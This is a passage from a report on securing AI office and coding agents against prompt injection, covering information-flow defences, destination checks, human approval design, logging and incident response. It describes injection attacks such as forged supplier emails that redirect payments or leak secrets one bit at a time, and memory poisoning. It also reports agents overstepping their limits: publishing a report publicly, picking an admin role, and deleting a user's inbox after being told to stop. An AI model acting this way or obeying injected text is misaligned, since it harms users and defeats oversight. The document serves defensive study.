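3. The supplier's email contains an injection that makes the model answer yes only if the notes show that the firm would pay more than a certain price.
4. The plan follows the matching branch and sends the reply.

Both words come from the clerk's request, so their labels are public and the message passes the check. But the supplier now knows whether the firm's limit is above that price. By repeating this with ten emails and choosing a new price each time, the supplier could find the limit among 1,024 possible values.

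The labels follow data from one value to the next, but they don't record that the secret notes determined which branch ran. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap in FIDES's guarantee and accept it because a stronger guarantee would roughly mean forbidding all public messages after any call that might have read a secret. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values according to the decisions that led to them. Dongol says this mode is designed to prevent the leak, but he doesn't test it.

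### A formal definition of a secure agent

The classic definition of secrecy, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on a secret. That would rule out an assistant that tells people when its user is free to meet. Dongol instead proposes relative security, which compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and controls but whose model never obeys untrusted text.

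Take two runs, r₁ and r₂, that start with different secrets. They leak the difference if the attacker does the same thing in both but sees different results:

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

The real agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets it leaks in this way, the reference agent also has two runs that leak that pair. The attacker may need to send the reference agent a different message to get the leak.

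For example, Dongol describes a user who authorises an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injection makes the assistant send the calendar, this is secure under the definition, because the attacker could have obtained it by requesting a meeting. But if an injection makes the assistant add a password reset code to the reply, this is a leak, because the reference agent would never send the code.

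The definition can classify an agent as secure even when it leaks too much. Suppose an assistant tells callers whether their guess at a door code is right. If a caller guesses one of any two possible codes, the reference agent's answer reveals which of the two is correct. The real agent therefore counts as secure even if an injection makes it send the entire code, although an honest caller learns only whether one guess was right. Dongol acknowledges this and defines a stricter version that rejects such an agent.

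His main theorem concerns a fence, a control that removes tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the fence removes every tool that an injection could call and never gives one back, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan is. This corresponds to the trusted-action rule in FIDES, applied to the whole context. The theorem has several conditions:

- A trusted program runs a plan that the agent fixed before reading anything untrusted.
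- Every tool call and every read passes through the control.
- The attacker can't see refused calls or the timing of the agent's steps.
- Each injection adds a single call, and the model doesn't use a secret or an earlier refusal to decide when to obey.
- No tool returns a reply that depends on the agent's query, as a search engine run by the attacker would.

Small changes to the fence can make it fail. If the office assistant loses its mail tool after reading an email and gets it back for the next job, the email may still be in the context, and instructions in it could make the assistant misuse the tool. Dongol shows that the fence can return tools safely if the agent first starts a new session that carries nothing over from earlier ones. In his model of a 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory, the first session saves an attacker's instruction and the next one loads it while the agent still has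 its tools. Treating the loaded memory as untrusted restores the protection.

The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the theorem and verdicts on 25 small example agents. Dongol used Claude Code to help write the proofs, which come to about 31,600 lines. Isabelle checks every step, so readers don't have to trust Claude Code's reasoning. But Isabelle can't check whether a commercial agent meets the theorem's conditions, and agents that choose their next action after reading each result don't meet them.

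Relative security also covers only leaks. Dongol excludes attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, so proving the office assistant relatively secure would not show that it refuses forged invoices. An assistant that refused every call would also count as relatively secure.

### Checking only the destination

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) tracks much less. It checks where each action is directed, such as the recipient of an email or the account that receives a payment. It lets the model read untrusted text without ever marking the whole context as untrusted.

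The check uses the structure of tool results. A mail tool returns the sender's address in a field meant for addresses, separate from the message body, which can contain any text. SPILLWAY works roughly like this:

1. When a tool that only reads data returns a result, the harness records the addresses, account numbers and similar values in fields meant for them. It ignores values in free text.
2. Before the model reads the result, fixed rules remove passages that look like injections, including fake message markers and claims that a supplier's account has changed. SPILLWAY keeps a record of what it removed.
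3. When the agent proposes an action, the harness checks its destination. The destination passes if the user named it, or if it's in the record from step 1 and doesn't also appear in free text. Fixed rules allow a few other cases, such as an address in a document that the user told the agent to use.
4. If the check refuses, a second language model can approve some calls. It has to agree both that the user's request implies this recipient and that the user asked for this action. The harness never asks it about a destination in the removed text.

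If a forged email gives a new bank account number in its body, the office assistant can read the number, but the check blocks any payment to that account. Rewording the email doesn't help the attacker, as it might against a detector, because the check depends on the number and not on the argument around it.

The second model is less dependable. When Lim and colleagues ran SPILLWAY without the rules that remove suspicious passages, this model approved a transfer to the attacker's account after a user asked the agent to "pay the bill". When the rules were on, they removed the text containing the account number, so the harness didn't request approval for the transfer.

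They tested SPILLWAY with three models in AgentDojo's four environments, making 12 combinations. The standard attack never redirected an action when SPILLWAY was in use, whereas MELON, Progent and DRIFT each let some attacks through in 7 to 11 of the combinations. The models also completed more user tasks under attack on average with SPILLWAY than with any other defence tested. SPILLWAY added less than one model call and half a second per task, while the other three added 2.2 to 13.6 calls on one of the models.

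SPILLWAY also outperformed ROPE, a similar defence in which a model first decides which sources may supply values for the user's task. Lim and colleagues compared the two on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, where many tasks involve sending something to a recipient found in outside text. SPILLWAY stopped every attack that tried to redirect an action, while ROPE let attacks through in three of the seven environments. SPILLWAY also completed more tasks than ROPE in all seven.

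These results probably overstate how well SPILLWAY would do against a determined attacker. One of its rules removes text between the markers that AgentDojo's standard attack uses, so the system partly relies on the benchmark's own formatting. The team also wrote separate lists of tool and argument types for each benchmark, and a firm would have to do the same for its own tools. Some of the harder attacks came from AutoDojo and PISmith, but Lim and colleagues replayed them without adapting them to SPILLWAY. The PISmith attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time on average.

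The guarantee assumes that attackers can write only free text, but anyone who emails the office assistant also provides a sender's address, which goes into the record of acceptable destinations. An attacker could therefore inject a request for a reply containing the customer list, and that reply could pass the destination check if the attacker's address appeared only in the sender field. Lim and colleagues treat this case as a separate stress test. FIDES's permitted-flow rule would block the reply because the attacker isn't among the people allowed to read the list.

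## Approval by people, logging and response to an attack

Software can trace an account number to a supplier's email, but it can't tell whether the supplier has changed banks. An employee can find out by phoning the supplier on a number the firm already has. Human approval is most useful for questions like this, which the agent can't answer from its own data. Some designs also rely on it more broadly. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, accepts it as supervision for an agent with all three risky properties. But people who get too many requests stop reading them, so the firm has to choose which actions should require approval.

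### Which actions should wait

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. Money transfers, deletions and outgoing messages needn't all follow the same procedure, but the deployer should choose an explicit rule for each. The office assistant could wait for approval before four kinds of action:

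- irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting a file
- costly ones, such as a payment above a limit the firm sets
- ones that involve a new recipient, such as the first payment to a supplier
- ones that widen permissions, such as sharing a folder or connecting another tool

Agents attempt such actions even when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic describes two cases that an automated check stopped. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

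A few actions should be impossible to approve with a click. Claude Code's automated judge now has a category of actions it should never allow, including sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The firm could treat changes to a supplier's bank details the same way and have someone in accounts make them without the assistant.

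The harness has to make the agent wait for a person's approval, because an agent can ignore an instruction to wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

### What the request should show

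Suppose a forged email has led the assistant to propose a payment to the wrong account. A useless request would read "The assistant wants to use the payment tool. Allow?" The employee has just asked for a payment, so the obvious answer is yes. A useful request would show the exact action, every value in it and the source of each value:

| Part of the payment | Value | Source | Firm's own record |
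|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Paper supplier | Employee's request | Existing supplier |
| Invoice | 2291 | Email received today from a new address | Matches an open order |
| Amount | $1,840 | Same email | Order is for $1,840 |
| Account | Ends in 4471 | Same email | **Account ends in 0926** |
| Can the firm undo it? | Only if the bank can recover the money | | |

Ordinary software should fill in this table from the call the harness is about to run. If the model wrote the request, an injection could make the model describe the payment as routine. The harness should run exactly what the employee approved and ask again if any value changes.

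An approval request can show the exact command an agent wants to run without explaining what it would do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that such requests contributed to 31. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. According to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, the automated reviewer in the code editor Cursor can open such a script before it decides. A request to a person should likewise describe what the script would do.

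There is some evidence that pointing out a mismatch would help. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily noticed errors that made a check fail visibly, but they often missed errors that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they did. A forged invoice resembles an error that passes the checks, and the bold entry in the table would make it more like one that fails visibly. The experiment didn't test approval requests, though, so this is only suggestive.

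The request also has to show how long the approval lasts. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. The second option saves time, but a "type" can be broad. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. For the office assistant, a safer lasting approval would be limited to one supplier, one recorded account and a maximum amount.

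Refusals need a scope too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing a single action or a whole approach. Otherwise, an employee who rejects a payment of $1,840 might next be asked to approve two payments of $920. To limit such persistence, Claude Code turns to a person after its automated judge blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

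### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in an earlier article. Most requests are probably harmless, so neither figure measures carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they read some requests.

To measure how often people wrongly approve requests, a researcher has to plant one they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people.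 Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care.

Yan tested people without a professional software background. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Not every approval was a serious mistake. For example, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% let it read private messages it didn't need. The simulation involved no real money or accounts.

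Another group set general rules before the day began and received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Part of the gap between this group and the one that decided on everything may come from who got asked, because people whose rules blocked an action never saw a request for it. That can't explain the whole gap, because 19 of all 35 people in this group clicked to approve a $25 airport lounge pass, compared with 11 of 34 in the other group. Cutting the number of requests evidently doesn't guarantee that people will read the rest more carefully.

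People describe their own habits more favorably. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent more autonomy.

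Other statements about fatigue are plausible, but they are opinion. The Frontier Model Forum worries that approval requests may create an "illusion of oversight" when people click through them. OpenAI says users approve commands they don't fully understand, and attributes this to fatigue, lack of expertise or both.

Companies increasingly have a second model handle most requests. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated judge blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Gomes and McPeak say Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. These are the vendors' own figures, and Cursor's figures don't show how often the reviewer is right. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

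### Every action or only a few

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the office assistant proposes 200 actions a day, of which 10 belong to the four kinds listed above. Suppose also that 90% of harmful proposals belong to those kinds, and that people check each request much more carefully when they get 10 a day than when they get 200.

| | Approve every action | Approve only the four kinds |
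|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 200 | 10 |
| Time per request | 4 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Total time per day | About 13 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Harmful proposals that a person sees, out of 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Share of those that the person refuses | 10% | 60% |
| Harmful proposals stopped, out of 100 | 10 | 54 |

The advantage depends almost entirely on the 60% refusal rate. If people refused only 10% of the harmful requests in both cases, selective approval would stop nine instead of ten, although it would still save time. It would stop more than ten if its refusal rate rose above about 11%. Yan's results caution against assuming that the rate will rise just because there are fewer requests. The firm could check by occasionally sending employees a harmless fake request, such as a payment to an account that doesn't exist, and counting how many refuse it.

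In this example, ten harmful proposals never reach a person. One of them could be a web request with private data in its address, so the limits on tools and networks have to cover actions that don't require approval.

### Questions a perfect model couldn't answer

Xiang and colleagues argue that some decisions need a person however good the model becomes, because the user's request doesn't contain the information needed to make them. In their simplest example, a user asks an agent to summarise all urgent emails. "Urgent" could mean that an email mentions a deadline within 24 hours, or that it carries a particular label. An attacker could exploit this ambiguity by putting a deadline in an email.

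In the second example, a developer asks a coding agent to look into a new bug report and propose a fix. The report includes steps for reproducing the bug, one of which downloads a script from the internet and runs it. Running the script may be the quickest way to do what the developer asked, but the script could steal passwords or alter the project. The developer wants the bug reproduced but presumably doesn't want to run a stranger's code unchecked, and hasn't said which matters more.

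This example is weaker support for asking a person to approve every time, because someone at the company could set a policy once. The policy could forbid outside code in general, or allow it only on an isolated machine with no passwords or network connection. Xiang and colleagues leave isolation outside the scope of their paper.

They suggest settling such questions at the start of a task, so that the agent interrupts less later. They compare this to a new human assistant, who asks many questions at first and fewer after learning the employer's preferences. An employee could tell the office assistant that an urgent invoice is one due within two working days according to the purchase order. The employee gives this definition before the assistant reads any mail, so an attacker can't influence the definition.

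It may be hard to get people to decide in advance. In Yan's experiment, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Narrower questions might get more definite answers, because few people want to allow or forbid all spending.

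Xiang and colleagues also suggest that a system could learn a user's preferences from past decisions. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. If an employee has clicked "yes" 40 times without reading, a system that learns from those clicks will repeat the same carelessness in later decisions.

### What to log

When something goes wrong, the firm needs to work backwards from the action to the text that caused it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the harness is a natural place to keep records, because the agent's actions pass through it. For the office assistant, it should record:

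1. the employee's request, along with the versions of the model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions
2. every piece of text that entered the context, with its source and time of arrival
3. every tool call, with its exact values, where each value came from, the credential it used and the result
4. every call that a rule or a person allowed or refused, and what the person saw when deciding
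5. every entry written to memory or read from it, with the session that created it

A false value is fairly easy to trace. If the assistant paid an account ending in 4471, an investigator can search the recorded context for that number and find the forged email. An injected instruction may be harder to trace, because the log records what the model read but not which passage prompted the call. The investigator can replay that step several times on an isolated copy, with and without the suspect email. If the call appears only when the email is present, the email is probably the cause. Asking the assistant why it made the payment is much less reliable, since the injected text may also have included instructions for answering that question.

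The assistant must not be able to edit or delete the log. Anthropic's rules for its automated judge treat disabling logging as dangerous in itself.

Such a log puts privacy at risk. It would contain private mail, payroll figures and everything employees have asked the assistant, so it would be another store of data worth stealing. It could also let managers monitor their staff. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring among its open research questions.

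The firm can reduce the risk of keeping a log by never recording passwords or tokens, restricting access to a few investigators and deleting old entries. For mail, the log could store a reference to the message instead of a second copy, but investigators couldn't read the message if someone deleted the original. The log needs full copies of web pages because their owners can change them. A poisoned memory may do nothing for weeks, so entries deleted too soon could be missing when investigators need them.

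### Responding to an attack

Suppose someone in accounts notices that the assistant has paid the account ending in 4471. The firm should phone its bank immediately, since the chance of recovering the money may shrink by the hour. Meanwhile, it can deal with the assistant in this order:

1. **Stop the agent.** Pause every session and scheduled job, including those of any agents it passes work to. Keep the contexts and logs, because deleting a session would destroy evidence.
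2. **Revoke its credentials.** Cancel tokens and open logins as well as passwords. If an attacker's program ran on the assistant's computer, assume that it copied every credential it could reach.
3. **Find the source text.** Trace the payment back to the email, then search other mailboxes and the shared drive for the same sender, wording or account number. Move what turns up to a place the assistant can't read.
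4. **Clean the memory.** Delete what the assistant saved after reading the email, and anything later sessions derived from it. Check files, drafts and calendar entries that it wrote too.
5. **Check the outbound channels.** Look through sent mail, web requests, DNS lookups and images for private data. If the provider's servers made the requests, ask the provider for its records.
6. **Undo the changes.** Restore deleted files, reverse changes to sharing settings and correct any records the assistant altered. If private data left the firm, tell the people affected, because nobody can call it back.
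7. **Add the case to the tests.** Recreate the attack on the test copy, with different wordings and in other sources such as a shared file.

The firm stops the agent before revoking its credentials because pausing is usually quicker, and a misled agent can do more damage while someone looks for all its tokens. The firm then has to find the source of the false account number before cleaning the agent's memory, or the agent may read the same email and save the number again. Deleting only the email isn't enough, because the number may still be in the agent's memory.

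The rest of the forged email is also suspect, so the firm should recheck the invoice number, the amount and anything else from the same sender.

Before letting the assistant make payments again, the firm should fix whatever let the payment through and run the new tests. If the payment tool accepted any account number, the firm should make it take the account from the supplier records. If an employee approved the payment, the firm can check the log to see whether the approval request displayed the mismatch. The assistant could go back to finding invoices immediately, while someone in accounts makes the payments until the tests pass.
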